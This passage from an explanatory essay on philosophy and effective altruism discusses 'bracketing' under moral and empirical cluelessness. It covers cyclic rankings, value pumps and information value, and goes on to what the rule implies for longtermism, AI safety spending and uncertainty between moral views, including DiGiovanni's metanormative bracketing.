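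Clifton concludes that we still need to study side effects when we use bracketing. Some of these could be large. One commenter estimated that stunning farmed shrimp electrically improves their welfare by 0.136 quality-adjusted life years per kilogram, and that replacing farmed shrimp with farmed fish changes the welfare of ants, mites, nematodes and other soil animals by 364 in the same units. The effect on soil animals would then be larger than the benefit to the shrimp if stunning caused even 0.04 per cent of the affected shrimp consumption to be replaced with fish. He assumed that an animal's welfare scales with the square root of its number of neurons, and a different assumption could change his estimates greatly.

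### A circle of three actions

Even with the locations settled, both versions of bracketing can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. Kollin and colleagues show this with an example involving two people and an event *e* whose probability *p* could be anything from 0 to 1.

| | If *e* happens: Ann, Ben | If *e* does not happen: Ann, Ben |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2 | 2, 10 |
| B | 1, 20 | 1, 2 |
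| C | 0, 10 | 0, 20 |

Ben expects 10 − 8*p* under A, 2 + 18*p* under B and 20 − 10*p* under C. The actions therefore differ as follows.

| | Ann | Ben | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | 1 | −18 to 8 | −17 to 9 |
| B minus C | 1 | −18 to 10 | −17 to 11 |
| C minus A | −2 | 8 to 10 | 6 to 8 |

When we compare A with B, or B with C, we drop Ben and rank the first option higher because it is better for Ann. When we compare C with A, we can keep both people, and C ranks higher because Ben's gain outweighs Ann's loss. The ranking is circular because the rule sets aside different people in different comparisons.

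Some philosophers, including John Broome, think that "better than" cannot go in circles because of what the words mean. Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels deny this. Kollin and colleagues do not take a side. They say that their ranking can determine which of two actions to choose without determining which is better. When there are more than two options, they treat each pairwise ranking as tentative.

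A circle also seems to make choice impossible, since every option ranks below another. One answer is the uncovered rule, which political scientists use for majority votes that go in circles. An option covers a second option if it ranks above the second and above everything the second ranks above. We may choose any option that nothing covers. C ranks above A, for example, but does not cover it, because A ranks above B and C does not. None of the three covers another, so we may choose any of them. If we add a version of A that is slightly worse for everyone, A covers it, so we may not choose it.

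The uncovered rule makes choice possible, but it has a drawback that seems underappreciated. It permits A even though C's expected total is at least 6 higher on every distribution. Maximality applied to total value would forbid A. The main reason for preferring top-down bracketing was that it never contradicts a determinate comparison of totals, and that advantage is lost when the uncovered rule is used to choose.

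### Trading value away

The more serious objection is that someone with a circular ranking will give up value for nothing. Suppose you hold A and someone offers to swap it for A-minus, which is slightly worse for both Ann and Ben. If you refuse, you can swap A for B. If you refuse that too, you can swap A for C.

If you reason backwards, you start with the last offer, where you would take C because it ranks above A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and you would take B. The first offer is then a choice between A-minus and B, and A-minus ranks higher for the same reason that A does. So you accept A-minus, although you could have kept A for free, in what philosophers call a value pump.

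Kollin and colleagues reply by changing how you plan, borrowing from Wlodek Rabinowicz's rule of "wise choice". Under that rule, a plan must never give you a reason to abandon it partway, and it must not be worse than another such plan. They first apply this test to expected total value, then use bracketing to choose among the plans that pass.

You have four plans: accept A-minus, hold out for B, hold out for C, or keep A throughout. Keeping A fails because C has a determinately higher total at the last offer. Accepting A-minus fails because you could have planned to get C, which also has a determinately higher total. The remaining plans, B and C, have incomparable totals. Ann alone forms the maximal bracket-set, and she favours B, so you refuse the first offer and accept the second. More generally, the initial test removes every plan that gives up value without gaining anything in return,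 and bracketing cannot restore such a plan.

The repair sometimes overrides the pairwise ranking. A-minus ranks above B, yet you turn it down to get B. Kollin and colleagues accept this because they think determinate comparisons of total value should take precedence over bracketing. The same test would fix the one-off choice among A, B and C, where it would remove A and leave B as the only permissible option. It seems better to apply it there too than to have one theory for single choices and another for sequences.

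A defender of bottom-up bracketing can't use this justification, because they deny that total value takes precedence. One commenter proposed instead comparing totals at the first stage only when the comparison is determinate for every person. That would stop this pump, since both Ann's and Ben's comparisons between A and C are determinate. But this test comes from bracketing itself rather than from an independent theory, and the commenter thought it therefore required a somewhat stronger commitment to one's plans.

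### When to find out more

A critic on the EA Forum worried that people who bracket will never learn about the things they set aside. They consider only effects they can already compare, and may lose influence over the problems that matter most. People who maximise expected value instead make provisional guesses about uncertain, high-stakes problems, act on those guesses, and improve them as results come in.

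One reply is that whether the information counts depends on whom the action affects and who benefits from what we learn. Suppose a pilot project's direct effect on one village could be anything from −5 to 5. If the information is worth 3 to a different village, we set aside the effect on the first village and count the information in full. If it is worth 3 to the same village, the total effect there ranges from −2 to 8. That could still be negative or positive, so we set aside all of it, including the information. The information would have to be worth at least 5 to that village to count.

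This answers the charge that bracketing always ignores information. It helps less with the remote effects that worried the critic, because learning about them would mostly benefit the people we are clueless about. DiGiovanni argues that even quiet research has unpredictable side effects. For instance, reflection might make one strategy more salient to you and lead you to do something worse than you otherwise would have.

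Kollin and colleagues admit that their rule may fail to recommend gathering information even when we clearly should. In the example of the two charities, the probability of depletion under the malaria gift, *d*, is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8. A hypothetical study would reveal *d* exactly, but the donor's time and trouble would reduce the total by 1. The donor would then give to whichever charity had the higher expected total. Compared with giving to the malaria charity immediately, doing the study first would change the total by between −1 and 65.

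The study is better if we count only its effects on the two children and the future, but worse if we count only its effects on the two children and the donor, because the donor pays for it and the malaria child may lose the net. Both are maximal bracket-sets, so top-down bracketing does not rank the study above giving straight away, and the donor may skip it. A donor who used a single probability distribution, spread evenly over the range, would expect the study to improve the choice by 3.2 and so would pay 1 for it.

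## What the rule implies for longtermism, AI work and moral uncertainty

Kollin and colleagues argue that bracketing favours neartermism over strong longtermism, the view that far-future effects matter most both to how good our options are and to what we ought to do. A donor with a single probability distribution can easily become a longtermist, because the future might contain so many people that even a tiny chance of improving it outweighs everything else. If she has a credal set instead, the same huge numbers can make every comparison of totals indeterminate, so that longtermism no longer guides her choice.

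We are generally clueless about how our actions affect people in the far future, but not about how they affect some people who are alive now or soon will be. If we should bracket, or set aside, the effects we are clueless about, then we should choose based on the nearer effects, contrary to longtermism.

The rule applies regardless of when effects occur, though. Suppose that making the nets leaves waste that is certain to poison a valley in 500 years, and that this harm is worth between −20 and −10. In the donation case, the malaria gift is better than the Make-A-Wish gift by 9 for the two children together. With the valley included, it is worse by between 1 and 11, while the rest of the future remains indeterminate. Both versions of bracketing would then favour Make-A-Wish because of an effect 500 years away.

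Near-term knock-on effects count too. Clifton asks what happens if the people we save eat meat and more farmed animals suffer as a result. If that harm were worth between −15 and −2, the children's welfare would favour the nets and the animals' welfare would count against them, so neither version would rank the two gifts.

The argument also needs more than cluelessness about the far future as a whole. In the judges' comments that Aldred and Tremlett (2026) published in *Results*, DiGiovanni observes that donating nets seems good for some far-future persons and bad for others. These effects conflict as Pat's and Quinn's did, so the argument leads to neartermism only if it uses regions of spacetime, or some other unit that combines these effects so that they can be set aside.

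### Whether we are clueless about AI risk and lock-in

In the best-known defence of longtermism, *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill deny that we are so clueless. They estimate that spending $1 billion on AI safety would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe by at least 0.001 percentage points. Every $100 would then do as much good as saving a hundred, a million or a trillion lives, depending on how large a future one expects. By comparison, GiveWell's figures for malaria nets work out at 0.03 to 0.13 lives per $100. Greaves and MacAskill also think no reasonable credal set includes a distribution on which AI safety work saves only 0.001 lives per $100, though they are less sure of this than they are that 0.001 would be unreasonable as a single estimate.

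An estimate as low as 0.001 lives per $100 would mostly reflect doubt about the direction of the effect. Even in the smallest of the three futures, $100 saves 100 lives if the spending can only help. To lower that to 0.001, the chance that the spending causes a catastrophe would have to be within one part in 100,000 of the chance that it prevents one. So the dispute is about whether any reasonable distribution makes backfiring at least as likely as success.

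Greaves and MacAskill think it is too pessimistic to insist that money spent on AI safety is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. This is a fair reply to someone who insists on it, but Kollin and colleagues don't have to. The comparison is indeterminate if even one probability distribution in the credal set makes success no more likely than backfiring.

Some longtermists appeal to lock-in events, after which the world would stay in much the same state for a very long time. We could then judge the long-run future without forecasting it century by century. Human extinction would be a bad lock-in, and a benevolent superintelligence that guaranteed a flourishing civilisation would be a good one. Kollin and colleagues reply that we can know which outcome is better without knowing which of our actions would bring it about.

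Friederich (2025) argues in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term* that serious attempts to shape the long-term future are prone to backfiring. Cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely. Research on new pathogens, meant to prevent pandemics, could help someone build a bioweapon. Publicity about catastrophic risks could alert malicious people to new ways of causing harm. Friederich is more hopeful about attempts to do good in the near term, where he thinks we can reduce the worry about complex cluelessness.

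These examples show that well-meant work can do harm, but not that a reasonable person could think harm is as likely as success. The stronger claim needs a separate argument for each intervention. That argument seems easier to make about publicity about AI than about telescopes that look for asteroids, which Greaves and MacAskill treat as their most scientifically robust case.

In Tremlett and DiGiovanni's *AMA* (2026), an online question session, Ben West asked for the clearest case of backfiring, where a new consideration had reversed a confident judgement. DiGiovanni suggested campaigns against eating beef, which many animal advocates would think harmful once they realised that people may switch to smaller animals and so eat many more of them.

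West was unconvinced by the examples from AI. Nick Bostrom had named the danger of drawing attention to harmful ideas in 2011, and by 2015 West had heard someone cite this danger to argue that early AI safety work did more harm than good. He thought people had misjudged a risk they already knew about. DiGiovanni answered that they knew of the risk but did not understand in detail how the harm might come about. He takes this as evidence that today's judgements are also missing something.

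West also guessed that most people in early AI safety thought their work could easily turn out to be harmful. Someone with a single probability distribution can accept that possibility and act on the average, but a credal set contains several distributions, whose averages can differ. Choosing one average over another requires a reason, and a history of misjudged risks makes such a reason harder to find.

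Greaves and MacAskill also consider unawareness. A would-be longtermist in the Middle Ages might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, without thinking of the benefits of science. They suggest adding a catch-all state to cover such gaps, and they believe their estimates remain reasonable with it included. Kollin and colleagues reply that adding a state whose probability is so uncertain should widen the credal set. DiGiovanni thinks a good enough theory could in principle end our cluelessness, and that advanced AI might help us find one, but he expects the theory would have to be extraordinarily complex.

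### Bed nets and AI

A commenter on Clifton's post pointed out that most longtermists think AI is fairly likely to soon kill many of the people who receive bed nets. A donor therefore can't set aside AI risk along with effects on the far future and conclude that the nets are better.

The reply was that an advocate of AI work must still show that some specific intervention lowers the risk in expectation, and that it does more than the alternatives for those whose welfare we have not set aside. The respondent doubted that we know of any such intervention, because we have little evidence about what determines whether it would prevent a catastrophe or cause one. They also doubted, less confidently, that AI work could beat the best animal welfare work once we set aside the far future.

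About 8 billion people are alive today. If spending $1 billion lowers the chance that AI kills them all by 0.001 percentage points, as Greaves and MacAskill estimate, it saves roughly 80,000 of them in expectation, at about $12,500 each. By GiveWell's figures, spending the same money on malaria nets does as much good as saving between 313,000 and 1.3 million children.

However, that estimate is a lower bound, and it implies only a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe. Someone who puts the chance at 10 per cent, and still expects $1 billion to prevent one catastrophe in a hundred, would expect to save 8 million people at $125 each. AI work would then be much more cost-effective than the nets, even counting only people alive today.

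Now suppose she cannot rule out that the spending would raise the risk by half as much. A $3,000 gift could then cause up to 12 deaths or save up to 24 lives, while the same gift to the malaria charity saves about one child. It is indeterminate which gift is better for everyone but that child. Both versions of bracketing would therefore favour the nets, just as they would if the people at risk from AI lived in the distant future.

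To overturn this verdict, an advocate of AI work has to show that, on every reasonable distribution, the work reduces the danger to people now alive by enough to beat the alternatives. A neartermist needs only one reasonable distribution on which it doesn't, but has to apply the same test to the nets or to animal welfare work, whose side effects on wild animals may be just as hard to assess. Unawareness can also widen the range of reasonable distributions for near-term effects if the mechanisms are unfamiliar enough.

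People who agree that AI is dangerous can still disagree about which actions help. Clifton gives the example of someone who works at a relatively responsible AI lab. Staying might be the best option under one probability distribution but terrible under another, where leaving to push for a pause in AI development looks better.

### Effects beyond our reach

Clifton thinks bracketing might also justify a limit that many longtermists already observe. They usually count all the value humanity could reach by settling space, but not the value in parts of the universe we can't causally affect, where there may be far more. Some people think our choices could still matter there through "acausal influence", because distant reasoners who resemble us may decide as we do.

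Someone who maximises expected value can't dismiss the possibility of influencing distant places just because it is unlikely. A one-in-a-million chance of influencing a billion times as much value as is within reach still counts for a thousand times as much in expectation. In Clifton's experience, many longtermists effectively ignore such possibilities because they seem absurd. Bracketing offers a better reason to ignore them, because we have no idea whether a given choice makes those distant places better or worse. If they count as separate locations of value, we can set them aside. He speculates that a future civilisation might have to do so permanently, because it might never learn how to weigh such effects.

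Longtermists who use this argument have to explain why they don't also set aside the ordinary far future. They would have to show that we can tell which actions improve the future we can reach, a claim that Friederich disputes, as do Kollin and colleagues. They cannot appeal to distance or strangeness, since neither matters under the rule.

### Leaving out a clueless moral view

DiGiovanni's extension of the rule, metanormative bracketing, addresses an embarrassing consequence of cluelessness. Suppose you kick a puppy in front of someone who works on AI safety. This might outrage them into working harder, which could help prevent human extinction or, if the work backfires, help cause it. So although the kick hurts the puppy, an impartial consequentialist with imprecise beliefs can't say that it makes the world worse.

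Let the kick cost the puppy 1 unit of welfare and have a one-in-a-million chance of spurring the onlooker on. Let the effect on extinction be worth 10 billion units for good or ill. If *p* is the probability that the extra work helps, the expected advantage of kicking is

−1 + 10,000(2*p* − 1).

If *p* could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, this runs from −2,001 to 1,999.

Other moral views forbid the kick, and a popular way to take them into account is to score each action on every view and average the scores, weighted by how much you trust each view. Suppose you give 90 per cent of the weight to the clueless view and 10 per cent to following your conscience, which scores the kick at −50 compared with not kicking. The average runs from about −1,806 to 1,794. The clueless view makes the whole average indeterminate, so you still can't rule out the kick.

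If the clueless view had a weight of only 1 per cent, the average would run from about −70 to −30, so the kick would be impermissible. MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord have proposed a more elaborate remedy that also fails when the clueless view has a high weight. DiGiovanni thinks the arguments for cluelessness are too strong to justify giving that view a low weight.

He instead applies bracketing to whole normative views, each of which combines a moral theory, principles for forming beliefs and a rule for making decisions. A set of views is a bracket-set if its weighted verdict is determinate, and we compare two actions using the maximal bracket-sets. In the puppy case, the only maximal bracket-set contains just the conscience view, so you shouldn't kick the puppy. The clueless view doesn't conflict with this verdict, because it doesn't favour kicking.

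A simpler method would count each view as a vote for every action it permits, weighted by your confidence in that view. The clueless view would count equally for every action, so the result would depend on the other views. But this method doesn't account for how much is at stake. If you are 51 per cent confident that shrimp hardly matter and would enjoy eating them, it favours eating them, even if eating them is a serious harm on the other view. Metanormative bracketing averages scores within a bracket-set, so a small benefit on one view can be outweighed by a large harm on another.

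### Dividing up moral views

DiGiovanni argues that views are the natural units here because we ask what each one recommends before we combine them. Using views as the units prevents you from splitting the clueless view and keeping only the future people whom the kick might help, since no remotely plausible view favours kicking overall. But it doesn't settle how to count the views.

Kuutti Lappalainen shows why this matters with the example of Elena, an engineer who finds a dangerous design flaw. Leaking it to the press would have the best consequences but would be disloyal, while reporting it internally would be loyal. She gives 60 per cent weight to a slightly partial consequentialism and 40 per cent to virtue ethics, but she could just as well divide each theory in two. The numbers below are invented and already include her weights.

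| View | Advantage of leaking |
|---|---|
| Consequentialism | 1 to 10 |
| – impartial | 5 |
| – partial | −4 to 5 |
| Virtue ethics | −2 |
| – honesty first | 2 |
| – loyalty first | −4 |

If Elena counts two views, they favour different options and their total ranges from −1 to 8. Each view alone is a maximal bracket-set, so she may choose either option. If she counts four, there are two maximal bracket-sets, one without the loyalty view and one without partial consequentialism. Both favour leaking, so she must now leak, even though her values and evidence haven't changed.

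DiGiovanni leaves this problem to later work, but maintains that the verdict about the puppy holds however we count the views. An entrant in the August competition proposed accepting only verdicts that hold on every reasonable way of dividing the views. That seems the natural fix, but it would settle fewer cases, and we would still have to decide which divisions are reasonable.

Another worry is that the rule treats moral and factual uncertainty differently. Suppose you aren't sure whether an action's effects fade after about a century. If your doubt is purely factual, it belongs inside a single view, and that view may still leave you clueless. If your doubt is about how to form beliefs, you can split the view in two, set aside the one that leaves you clueless and act on the other. It is odd that the source of the doubt matters so much, and DiGiovanni concedes that it is fair to be somewhat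 suspicious of giving normative views this special status.

### Careers, advice and very high stakes

DiGiovanni thinks metanormative bracketing plausibly favours neartermism. He finds impartial consequentialism and imprecise beliefs well motivated, and combining them with bracketing over consequences seems to favour nearer effects. Choosing a career in a longtermist cause may mean giving up a great deal of near-term good, so he thinks it is at least permissible to choose the neartermist option.

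Advice to a friend may be different. Suppose the friend is on the safety team at an AI lab and urgently needs your view on strategy. You would give up little near-term good by thinking it through, and the stakes are high on any longtermist view you take seriously. DiGiovanni thinks you would then have to give the advice that is best according to those views.

One objection is that if a trillion lives are at stake on a longtermist view and only one on a neartermist view, even 1 per cent confidence in the longtermist view should determine your choice of career. DiGiovanni replies that the two numbers are not on a common scale, because different kinds of reasons support them. For example, you might give a probability of 50 per cent both to a fair coin landing heads and to AI disempowering humanity, but the reasons for the coin's probability are much stronger.

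He considers three possible foundations for the longtermist number: precise probabilities, imprecise probabilities narrow enough to determine which action is better, and a direct intuition that an action's expected consequences are better. He finds all three weak. A direct intuition doesn't come from weighing the trillion lives, so their importance can't support it. He allows that favouring longtermism here would not be obviously unreasonable.

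Refusing to put the views on one scale blocks the objection, but it makes the remaining comparison hard to check. DiGiovanni has to judge, without numbers, that longtermist stakes are large enough to determine the advice to the friend but not the choice of career. A longtermist who finds precise probabilities less arbitrary than he does could use the same method and choose a career in AI safety.

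His case for a neartermist career also requires that bracketing over consequences can rank the careers, and he doubts that its best-motivated versions can. If they can't, metanormative bracketing sets them aside too. The longtermist views he considers poorly grounded may then be among the few that still rank one career above another.
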